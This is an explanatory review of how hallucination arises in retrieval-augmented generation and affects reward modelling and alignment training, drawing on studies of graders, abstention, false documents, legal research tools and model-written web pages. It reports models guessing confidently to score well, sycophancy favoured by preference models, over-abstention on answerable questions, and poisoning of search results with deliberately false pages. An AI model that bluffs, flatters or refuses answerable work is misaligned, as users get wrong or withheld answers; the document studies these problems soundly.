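# How hallucination affects retrieval-augmented generation and reward modelling, and why it matters for alignment training

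## Background: retrieval, reward models and the kinds of factual error

A language model continues text one small piece (a token) at a time, and it can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Researchers call such false output hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. A reader can look up a birthday, but errors are harder to catch once a model's output feeds into other systems. Models now write answers from documents that a search has found, and models wrote some of those documents. Models also grade the answers that developers use to train further models, including in alignment training, the stage meant to make a model helpful, honest and safe.

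### Faithful and correct

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to any content that the source document does not support, whether or not it is true. As models began to answer questions without a source document, it came to mean a fluent statement that is factually wrong. The same answer can therefore be a hallucination in one sense but not in another. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in open question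 answering might not, because it is true.

Broadly defined, a hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported by the sources the model was given. A statement is *faithful* if it agrees with those sources, even if they are wrong, and *correct* if it agrees with the facts, even if the sources do not contain them.

Suppose a model has to answer questions about an invented lighthouse using a tourist leaflet. The leaflet gives the correct year of construction, 1874, but misprints the height as 31 metres instead of 13.

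| The model's statement | Faithful to the leaflet | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse dates from 1874 | yes | yes |
| It is 31 metres tall | yes | no |
| It is 13 metres tall | no | yes |
| The lighthouse dates from 1892 | no | no |

All the answers except 1874 are hallucinations in the broad sense, but they need different remedies. A more accurate leaflet would fix the 31 metres answer, and closer reading of the leaflet would fix the 1892 answer. The 13 metres answer needs no correction unless the user wanted to know what the leaflet says.

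How often unsupported statements are true depends on the model. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to examine one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. The annotators found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. The paper distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the document, from extrinsic ones, which add material that is not there. Over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, however, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) report that much hallucinated content agrees with world knowledge and can supply useful background. The systems that Maynez and colleagues tested were small by present standards, and those pretrained on large bodies of text had the highest share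 of true additions. Today's models are trained on far more text, so that share has probably risen.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

A model's knowledge from training stops at a certain date and is patchy on obscure subjects. To fill these gaps, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches for documents when a question arrives and adds them to the model's input. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) named the method.

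In Lewis and colleagues' system, a neural network first turns the question into a query vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The search also needs an index, which the developers prepare in advance. Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and computed a vector for each. Traditional search engines instead use an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. *A Survey on Retrieval-Augmented Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) describes vectors as the preferred choice, but keyword search is still used. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use a keyword formula called BM25 to find evidence for checking answers.

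The system then ranks the passages by multiplying the query vector with each passage vector, and keeps those with the largest products. Lewis and colleagues kept the top five or ten during training. The product measures how well a passage matches the question, but not whether the passage is true. The system adds the text of the selected passages to the question, and the generator, a language model, writes the answer from this longer input.

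On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the system gave the exact reference answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 36.6% for the best model without retrieval in the comparison. Human raters compared 452 pairs of generated quiz clues. They judged the retrieval system's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs, and the clue from a similar model without retrieval more factual in 7.1%. When none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer, the system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly. Some of these answers may have come from clues in the passages, but others must have been correct without support from any document, like the lighthouse's 13 metres.

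Many systems add citations, either as the model writes or through a separate search afterwards. Evaluators usually test a citation with a classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another. A wrong answer can pass this test because, as Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, a model may cite accurately from a document that contains false information. An answer can also be correct while its citations do not support it, as *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) notes.

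Wallat and colleagues use "faithful" in a stricter sense than the one above, calling a citation faithful only if the document caused the model to write the statement. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations failed this condition because the model had produced the answer from its own parameters and then attached a document that happened to match. Most graders measure whether the answer and the document agree, but a grader that sees only those two texts cannot establish whether the document caused the answer.

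The 2020 pipeline searches once and then writes. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) surveys "agentic" versions, in which the model searches repeatedly and chooses each query based on earlier results. Repeated searching helps when the first search returns too little, because a single-pass system cannot search again. However, it also means that an early false statement can affect every later search.

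### Training on preferences

Pretraining produces a model that continues text plausibly but does not necessarily answer well. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers and usually follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as a way to train for goals that are hard to write down.

The model in training, called the policy, writes two or more answers to the same prompt. A person marks which one is better, and many such labelled pairs make up the preference data. Developers then fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The standard link between these numbers and the labels is the Bradley–Terry formula:

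P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of three points to 95%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the labels people gave as probable as possible under the formula.

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from an older theory of choice, in which a person perceives the value of each option plus some random noise and picks whichever seems higher. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores. Adding ten points to every answer to a prompt would not change them, so a high score by itself is little evidence of quality. The formula also assumes that the noise is random, so it treats a consistent bias among labellers as a real difference in value. If labellers choose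 a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one in three comparisons out of four, the best fit scores the wrong answer about 1.1 points higher (the natural logarithm of 3), and the formula has no term for truth that could correct this.

In the last step the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Lambert calls the reward at best a proxy for the real goal, and a policy that pursues a proxy too hard can raise its score without getting better. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

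average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Zeng and colleagues give the exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If the starting model gives the lighthouse's true height twice as often as the false one, and the reward model scores the false one a point higher, then with β at 2 the true height is still about 1.2 times as likely as the false one. With β at 0.5, the false height becomes almost four times as likely as the true one. The penalty limits how far a mistaken reward can shift the policy, but it limits improvements just as much because it doesn't depend on whether the reward is correct.

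Three variants of this procedure come up repeatedly in the research on factual errors.

AI feedback replaces the human labeller with a judge model, which is a language model prompted to score an answer or choose between two. The rest of the procedure can stay the same, but the labels now contain the judge's mistakes instead of a person's.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It rearranges the solution above and treats β × log(policy probability / starting probability) as the reward of an answer. Substituting this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula lets developers train the policy directly on the labelled pairs.

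Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to one prompt and scores each relative to the group. In Chen and colleagues' version, an answer's score is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. If two answers out of eight earn a reward of 1 and six earn 0, each of the two scores about +1.7 and each of the six about −0.6.

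### Graders and their errors

Rewards can also come from a verifier, which is a program or model that checks an answer against a reference solution, a test or retrieved documents. Lambert describes training on these verifiable rewards as the newest part of the process. A "grader" is anything that scores answers, whether a person, a reward model, a judge model or a verifier. A grader makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong answer and a false negative when it rejects a right one. In the group of eight, a wrong answer that the grader accepts gets the same push of +1.7 as a right one.

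Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that four rely on language models for grading, which may occasionally accept an incorrect bluff. Their main criticism, which would apply even if the graders made no mistakes, is that nine of the ten mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for declining to answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" scores 0. Retrieval does not remove this incentive, because guessing still has the higher expected score whenever the search fails to settle the question.

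A false statement can enter at six places, and the lighthouse can serve for all of them:

- The document: the leaflet misprints the height.
- The ranking: the search returns a leaflet about another lighthouse of the same name, or leaves the right one just outside the passages that go into the input.
- The answer: the model has the right leaflet in its input and still writes 1892.
- The label: a person who cannot check the height picks the answer that sounds surer of itself.
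- The reward model: after fitting many labels of that sort, it gives high scores to exact figures in a confident tone, including figures for buildings that no labeller ever saw.
- The verifier: it compares answers with the misprinted leaflet, accepts 31 metres (a false positive) and rejects 13 (a false negative).

An error in a document, a ranking or an answer makes the reply in which it occurs worse, but the damage can end there if nobody publishes that reply or trains on it. Errors in labels, reward models and verifiers affect the policy itself, so they can also change its answers to unrelated questions. How much damage these errors do depends on whether they are random or follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

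Alignment training is vulnerable to these problems because it has no separate graders for facts. According to Zeng and colleagues, the feedback combines experts' judgments of accuracy with their other preferences, and the reward model compresses both into one number. Lambert cites training models to be both helpful and harmless as an early success of RLHF. Judgments of harm often depend on facts. For example, someone comparing two answers about combining medicines has to know which combination is dangerous. Honesty depends on facts even more directly, because a grader can reward "I don't know" correctly only if it can tell which answers would have been wrong.

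There is evidence that the mixture does harm. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports research in which both people and preference models showed a bias towards sycophantic answers, which flatter the user's opinion, over truthful ones. On the other side, Kalai and colleagues cite RLHF, AI feedback and DPO as methods that have reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But a labeller or judge model has a fair chance of recognising those errors, so success with them does not show what happens when the grader has never come across the fact in question.

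## Answers written from incomplete or wrong documents

Retrieval works best when the search returns everything the answer needs. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit with 3,395 multiple-choice questions about South Korean fire-safety rules. Each question depends on two linked provisions, such as one that compares a storey's openings with its floor area and another that explains how to measure floor area. Qwen3-32B, an open model, answered 61% of the questions correctly without any documents and 86% with both provisions in its input. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, improved from 67% to 85%.

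The models did less well when Chae and colleagues supplied only the first provision. The correct answer was now an extra option, that the information given did not settle the question, and the prompt told the models to choose it if the evidence was insufficient. GPT-4o did so 72% of the time and Qwen3-32B 54%. Further training on legal texts made Qwen3-32B and a smaller version of it more accurate when given neither provision or both, but less likely to choose this option when one was missing.

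The test counts every other choice as a failure, although some of those choices were probably correct. Without any documents, GPT-4o had picked the right option for two thirds of the questions, so it could often have supplied the missing information from memory. Such an answer would be correct but unfaithful to the documents, and whether a developer should want it depends on how often the model's memory is right.

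### Deciding whether the documents are sufficient

Chae and colleagues knew which provision was missing because they had removed it, but in ordinary use nobody knows whether a search has returned enough. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose a test for this in *Sufficient Context*. They call the retrieved text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, where "plausible" means an answer of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace. Text that contradicts itself or leaves out a step is insufficient. For example, a passage that gives only the birthplace of Bob's mother is insufficient for working out where Bob was born, but it becomes sufficient if it adds that all her children were born in New York.

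A developer can apply the test without knowing the true answer, and so can use it while a system is running. For the same reason, false text can pass. The leaflet that misprints the lighthouse's height as 31 metres counts as sufficient because it gives a height.

Joren and colleagues automated the test with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their prompt contains the definition, one worked example and instructions to break the question into steps, answer each step from the text and then give a verdict. To check these verdicts, people labelled 115 difficult examples, many of which included passages that named the right person or thing without answering the question. Gemini agreed with the human label in 93% of cases. A much simpler check, searching the text for the known right answer, agreed in 81%. With only 115 examples, Gemini's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 96%.

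The rater then labelled three larger sets of questions, including FreshQA and Musique. FreshQA asks about facts that change over time and comes with hand-picked web pages, and 77.4% of its questions had sufficient context. Musique requires a model to combine facts from several passages. Only 44.6% of its questions had sufficient context, even though the benchmark includes the passages.

### Abstention with and without documents

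The results on the 115 human-labelled examples are the easiest to interpret because they do not depend on the automatic rater. The context was sufficient for 63 examples and insufficient for 52.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient: correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
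| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Better search would not remove all the errors, since three of the four models got at least one question in eight wrong even with sufficient context. With insufficient context, every model abstained at least half the time, but three were wrong on more than a third of the questions. Joren and colleagues found that models with insufficient context tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained on the larger sets, especially on questions that take several steps.

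Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less when given documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 100% of questions without documents and 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. They suggest that the presence of any text may raise a model's confidence.

The figure for Gemini is weaker evidence of harm than it looks. The 100% matches its result on FreshQA, where the answers keep changing, so a model without documents has good reason to decline. That reason mostly disappears once it has pages that answer most of the questions. Results for Mistral 7B, a small open model, show the effect on errors more clearly. On Musique, documents cut its abstentions from 29.8% to 11.8%, but its correct answers rose from 6.6% to 28.8% and its wrong answers fell from 63.6% to 59.4%. On HotpotQA, another set with many multi-step questions, abstentions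 rose slightly, from 7.6% to 9.2%, while wrong answers fell from 60.4% to 44.2%. Retrieval reduced errors on both sets, though on Musique the model also abstained much less often and was still wrong more often than right.

The larger commercial models also answered many questions correctly from insufficient context. GPT-4o did so for 61.4% of such questions on Musique and 44.1% on FreshQA. Some were yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time. In other cases the model had learned the answer in training, or the documents supplied some of the facts needed and the model supplied the rest. For example, one question is about an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* and her role in a television series. The retrieved text lists the film's actresses, and a model trained on information about the series can work out the rest.

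### Making a system abstain

A system that declined to answer whenever the context was insufficient would lose all these correct answers. Joren and colleagues therefore combine a judgement of whether the context is sufficient with the model's confidence in its own answer. For open models, they sample 20 answers and ask the model repeatedly whether they are right. For commercial models, where so many calls would cost too much, they ask for the two likeliest answers and a probability for each. A logistic regression then combines these signals into one estimate of the probability that the answer is a hallucination. The system abstains when this probability exceeds a limit set by the developer, who might choose a strict limit for medical questions and a looser one for creative writing.

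This method, called selective generation, raised the share of the system's answers that were correct by 2–10%. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the questions on HotpotQA, it gained over 5% compared with using its confidence alone. For Gemma on Musique, the fitted formula gave the verdict on the context a weight of zero, so the verdict did not help.

Selective generation leaves the model unchanged, but Joren and colleagues also tried training Mistral 7B to abstain. They used 2,000 examples, and in 400 with insufficient context they replaced the answer with "I don't know". The trained model abstained on 2.2% of Musique questions, down from 11.8% before training, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. When they trained it on the original answers alone, it never abstained, so the replacements had some effect. But the other 1,600 examples all gave answers, probably including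 many that the context did not support, and so taught the model to guess. The training was also unstable, so the result is better evidence against this training setup than against training for abstention in general.

Models from 2025 show the same trade-off but handle it very differently. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests models without documents, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) gives models documents and measures over-abstention, meaning refusals to answer when an answer was available. Claude Sonnet 4 over-abstained 25.9% of the time, GPT-5 6.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.6%. Claude Sonnet 4's caution also helped when the documents contradicted each other. It detected the contradiction and abstained in every such task, while many other models relied on a single source. When evidence was missing, many models still filled the gap with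 plausible but unsupported statements.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compares three commercial retrieval systems that had similar accuracy on the questions they answered. OpenAI's was right on 98.0% of them, CustomGPT.ai's on 97.5% and Google's Gemini on 97.0%. They abstained on 3.3%, 11.1% and 0.2% of questions respectively. A benchmark that counted only correct answers would rank Gemini first, with about 96.8% of all questions right against 94.8% for OpenAI. But Gemini also gave the most wrong answers, on about 3.0% of all questions against 1.9% for OpenAI. OpenAI's system scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least about twice the credit for a right one.

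The type of search also affects how often an agent declines to answer when the evidence is missing. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three datasets and then let search agents look for them. An agent with a conventional hybrid search refused to answer 76.7% of the time and gave unsupported wrong answers 12.8% of the time. An agent that wrote logical keyword queries refused 82.8% of the time and gave unsupported wrong answers 8.3% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to repeated keyword queries finding nothing, which is a clear sign that the evidence may not exist, whereas a search by similarity can keep returning related passages that do not answer the question.

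### When the document is false

A false document is harder to handle than a missing one because the text may look correct. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each model answered first from memory and then with a document in which the researchers had changed the answer, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. One question was about the maximum daily dose of a drug, which was 30 mg. From memory, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It accepted the document's figure when the document gave 30 or 45 mg, but kept its answer of 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

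When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the false answer 61% of the time, while Claude Opus, the most resistant of the six models, did so 31% of the time. The models made the opposite mistake, keeping their own wrong answer when the document was right, only 4% to 7% of the time. They were more likely to follow the document when they had been unsure of their first answer and when the document's figure was close to it. Misprints and outdated figures are often close to the truth, so models may adopt real errors more often than these averages suggest.

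Deferring to the document is still sensible if the documents are good. Consider only the cases where the model and the document disagree and one of them is right, and let *p* be the share in which it is the document. On Wu and colleagues' figures, GPT-4o gives the right answer in this share of cases:

0.903*p* + 0.327(1 − *p*)

When a document contradicts the model's own answer, always copying the document is more accurate than relying on GPT-4o's judgment if the document is right in more than about 77% of such disagreements. For Claude Opus, the threshold is about 86%. A carefully edited medical reference is probably right often enough to exceed both thresholds, but pages found by searching the open web may not be, particularly where models wrote some of them.

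This calculation helps explain why some researchers train models to disregard their own knowledge, as in *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). If that training succeeds completely, the model will repeat whatever the documents contain, including the figure of 31 metres for the lighthouse.

Telling a model to abstain does not solve the problem either. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models with five passages per question. One condition replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible false one and treated abstention as the only right response. As the title indicates, prompting did not reliably make the models abstain. A rater for sufficient context would not catch the substitution, because the altered passage still answers the question. The model can notice that the passage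 conflicts with its own knowledge only if it already knows the fact.

### An audit of legal research tools

Law should suit retrieval well, because publishers maintain large, curated collections and lawyers expect citations. Some providers advertised their products on this basis in 2023 and 2024, and LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, using Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the tests, so they could not select only those that made the products fail. The set included 80 general research questions, 70 about particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 30 about simple facts and 22 with a false premise.

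The audit counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations count as incomplete. Legal experts graded the answers by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, relabelled 48 answers and agreed in 85.4% of cases.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
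| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4, which answered without documents, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. The gap between GPT-4 and the retrieval tools probably overstates the benefit of retrieval, because the researchers' prompt told GPT-4 not to hedge unless it had to. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was also low mostly because many of its answers were incomplete. Among its complete answers, about 45% contained a hallucination, roughly the same as Westlaw's. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to include a false statement.

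The products showed users which documents they had retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could look for the causes of each error. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations in Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those in Westlaw. The main cause in Westlaw was faulty reasoning, which contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. Westlaw often retrieved useful documents but misinterpreted them, and it reported several rulings as the opposite of what the court had decided. Ask Practical Law AI applied a standard for abortion cases that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, even though it cited three articles that discussed the change.

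Other errors came from accurate documents that no longer applied. A court opinion still accurately records the court's decision after a higher court overrules it, so an answer can describe the opinion correctly but misstate current law. Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and removed any to overruled cases. If so, lawyers would lose the citation when they most needed to check it.

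Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to its Westlaw tool and, as LawNext (2024) reported, agreed only after the first version of the audit came out, so the tool's results were not added until May 2024. Magesh and colleagues published the audit in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025, but the tests date from spring 2024, and LexisNexis had released a new version of its product before the journal version appeared.

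LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes two later tests of other products. In an October 2025 report by the evaluation company Vals AI, specialist legal tools scored 78–81% for accuracy, ChatGPT with web search scored 80%, and human lawyers scored 69%. In a randomized trial with 127 law students, those who used Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, made about as many hallucination errors as students without AI. Students who used o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model without retrieval, produced better analysis but introduced hallucinations. These results are more favourable to retrieval than the audit's, although the trial measured finished work, which the students had a chance to correct.

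## Model-written text used as evidence, on the web and inside research agents

The legal research tools searched collections that publishers maintain. Nobody maintains the open web like that, and language models now write some of the pages that other models retrieve. Research agents, which run many searches to produce one long report, also write from their own summaries of the pages they find. A hallucination in one model's output can therefore become evidence for another model's answer. The damage depends on how often the model-written text is false, and on how often a later step corrects or ignores the errors.

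### Synthetic pages in search results

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) simulated a web that gradually fills with model-written pages. They drew 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries with human-checked reference answers, and found ten web pages for each using Google. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then wrote 20 synthetic pages per question. Each page merged a random selection of the ten originals into one article, and the researchers prompted the model to include distinctive words from the originals so that the article would rank well in searches. In a separate experiment, the synthetic pages were deliberately misleading and did not draw on the originals.

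Yu and colleagues added one synthetic page per question in each of 20 rounds, so the synthetic share of the pool rose from zero to two thirds. At each stage a ranker selected ten pages, GPT-5-nano answered from them, and a larger model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether the answer matched the reference. One ranker was BM25, the keyword formula, and the other was GPT-5-nano. These are the results under BM25:

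| Synthetic share of the pool | Merged pages: share of top ten | Answer accuracy | False pages: share of top ten | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 0% | 68.2% |
| 33% | 43% | 69.5% | 14% | 67.9% |
| 50% | 68% | 69.1% | 24% | 66.8% |
| 67% | 81% | 67.7% | 19% | 65.6% |

Merged pages were overrepresented in the top ten. By the last round, a merged page had about a 40% chance of selection, compared with about 19% for an original page. Merged pages also received 87% of the citations, yet accuracy stayed near 68%. When GPT-5-nano ranked the pages, merged pages filled 80% of the top ten and accuracy was 70.2%, up from 68.4% at the start.

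Accuracy held up because the merged pages were better evidence. GPT-5-mini judged 66.8% of them correct, compared with 51.7% of the originals. An article made from several pages can include the right answer if any one of those pages does, and GPT-5-nano may also have dropped claims that the other pages contradicted. If BM25 chose typical pages of each kind, the share of correct pages in the top ten rose from 52% to about 64%. The answers did not improve to match, probably because the merged pages contained little information that the ten originals lacked.

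Yu and colleagues call the overall process retrieval collapse. In the first stage, synthetic pages crowd out other sources while the answers still look good. In the second, false pages enter the results. The experiments test each stage separately, so they do not show that the first makes the second worse. They also do not establish that the original pages were human-written, since Google may have returned some written by a model.

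Losing independent sources is still a problem, even though accuracy did not fall. Twenty articles derived from the same ten pages may look like twenty sources that agree, and a model that treats repetition as confirmation will overestimate the evidence. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, found signs of this in six research agents, including those of Google and OpenAI. They clustered each agent's retrieved passages by meaning and looked at the quarter of clusters most relevant to the question. The agents left 84% of the small clusters unused but only 74% of the large ones, although the two groups were almost equally relevant. A point repeated on many pages was therefore more likely to enter the report, even if the pages had copied it from one another.

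### The effect of deliberately false pages

With the false pages, accuracy under BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. Yu and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that such pollution harms the final answers whichever ranker a system uses.

An accuracy of 68% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of √(0.68 × 0.32 / 1000), or about 1.5 percentage points. If the first and last figures came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.1 points, so a drop of 2.6 points could easily be chance. Yu and colleagues used the same questions throughout, which makes the comparison more precise. The gain in precision depends on how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and the paper does not give those counts.

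The results with GPT-5-nano as the ranker give a better idea of the noise. False pages never made up more than 0.1% of its top ten, yet accuracy still varied between 66.6% and 69.0% across measurements, a range nearly as large as the whole drop under BM25. In the last round it was 67.9%, half a point below the starting figure. The steady decline under BM25 makes a small real effect there somewhat more likely, but there is no sign of harm with GPT-5-nano. A single model, GPT-5-mini, made all the judgements, and the paper reports no human check of them.

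The false pages pushed original pages, some of which contained the right answer, out of the top ten, and this may have caused most of any real drop under BM25. The false pages took up about a fifth of the top ten but received only 0.5% of the citations, so deception may have contributed little. It remains possible, though, because citations are an imperfect guide to what influenced an answer, as Wallat and colleagues showed.

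This result is much milder than the one in *ClashEval*, where false documents often overrode GPT-4o's correct answers. The models and questions differ, and so does the amount of competing evidence. In *ClashEval* the model saw a single altered document, while here it saw about eight original pages alongside the false ones. A false page is probably most dangerous on subjects that few other pages cover. A test for sufficient context would not catch such a page.

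### A model-written encyclopedia as a cited source

Outside the laboratory, chatbots have cited text written by another company's model. In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by its language model, Grok. According to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source multiple times*, the Guardian put more than a dozen questions to ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2, and the answers cited Grokipedia nine times. One answer repeated claims known to be false about the historian Sir Richard Evans and his work as an expert witness in David Irving's trial. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, also cited Grokipedia in answers about petroleum production and Scottish ales.

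ChatGPT cited Grokipedia on more obscure subjects, but not when the Guardian asked it to repeat widely publicised falsehoods, such as those about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. On obscure subjects, a search returns fewer competing pages and the model is less likely to have learned the facts in training.

In the Evans case, ChatGPT repeated a false claim from a Grokipedia page written by Grok, another company's model, and cited the page. The case does not show that Grok invented the claim, because Grokipedia adapts some articles from Wikipedia and Grok may have picked it up from something a person wrote. A reader who followed ChatGPT's citation would have found a page that agreed with the answer, so the answer was faithful to its source but still wrong. A verifier that searches the same web could accept the claim for the same reason.

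Estimates of how often ChatGPT cites Grokipedia vary widely. The News International's *ChatGPT and Google Gemini increasingly cite Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* reports figures from two marketing companies. Ahrefs found Grokipedia cited in more than 263,000 ChatGPT responses to 13.6 million prompts, or about 1.9%, while English Wikipedia appeared in about 21%. Profound put Grokipedia's share of ChatGPT's daily citations at only 0.01–0.02%. Ahrefs measured a share of responses and Profound a share of citations, but that difference alone would explain the gap only if each response had about a hundred citations, so the companies probably sampled very different prompts. Neither figure shows how many of the cited statements were false.

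Errors on such a site can also last a long time. Users can suggest changes to Grokipedia's articles but cannot make them. Antipov (2026), in *Grokipedia Маска тихо сломалась*, reported in August that the site had gone about three months without updates and had 13,000 edits waiting, while AI services continued to draw on it. In November, Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, credited Grokipedia with finding details in obscure corners of the internet. Such details could make the site a likely search result for questions on which few other pages could contradict it.

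In the first experiment, excluding all model-written text from the search index would have removed pages that were right more often than the originals. Yu and colleagues suggest filters that flag fluent pages with few traceable sources before indexing. This targets the right problem, because the origin of a claim matters more than whether a model wrote the sentence. But Yu and colleagues did not test the filters, and a false claim with a real citation could pass them.

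### Research agents that read their own summaries

A research agent can also create this problem on its own. Most such systems divide the work among several components, each a language model with its own instructions. A searcher returns extracts or summaries of web pages, a researcher turns these into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Some systems add other components, such as a reporter that drafts the chapters.

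Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, measured the mistakes of each component in MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q, the three systems that led the open-source ranking of a widely used benchmark for research reports. For each sampled sentence, GPT-5-mini looked for supporting passages in the material that the component had received. A sentence counted as a hallucination if the passages did not fully support it. For supported sentences, GPT-5-mini also checked whether the passages had citations and whether the sentence carried over the right ones.

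| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Searcher's summaries | 62.0% (several pages each) | 0.9% (one page each) | 14.9% (one page each) |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's draft | no such component | 61.6% | no such component |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Each percentage is the share of sentences or snippets with a mistake, based on 110 to 200 samples from 20 research questions. Human annotators labelled 50 of the AI-Q sentences, and the automatic label matched theirs for 76% of them. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but most differences in the table are far larger.

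Extracted snippets were reliable because they are copied from one page and can fail only if the extract loses important context. AI-Q's summaries, which combine the top results for a search, had a mistake rate of 62.0%, about 16 times as high. Tavily, a commercial search service, writes these summaries, so the rate does not measure AI-Q's own models.

The number of sources a model works from seems to matter at least as much as its size. In MS-Agent, GPT-5-nano summarised one page at a time and made mistakes in 0.9% of sentences. GPT-5-mini, a larger model, wrote the notes and the draft from several sources and made mistakes in roughly half of its sentences. Model quality still matters, since TrajectoryKit's one-page summaries, written by the small open model gpt-oss-20b, had a much higher mistake rate than MS-Agent's.

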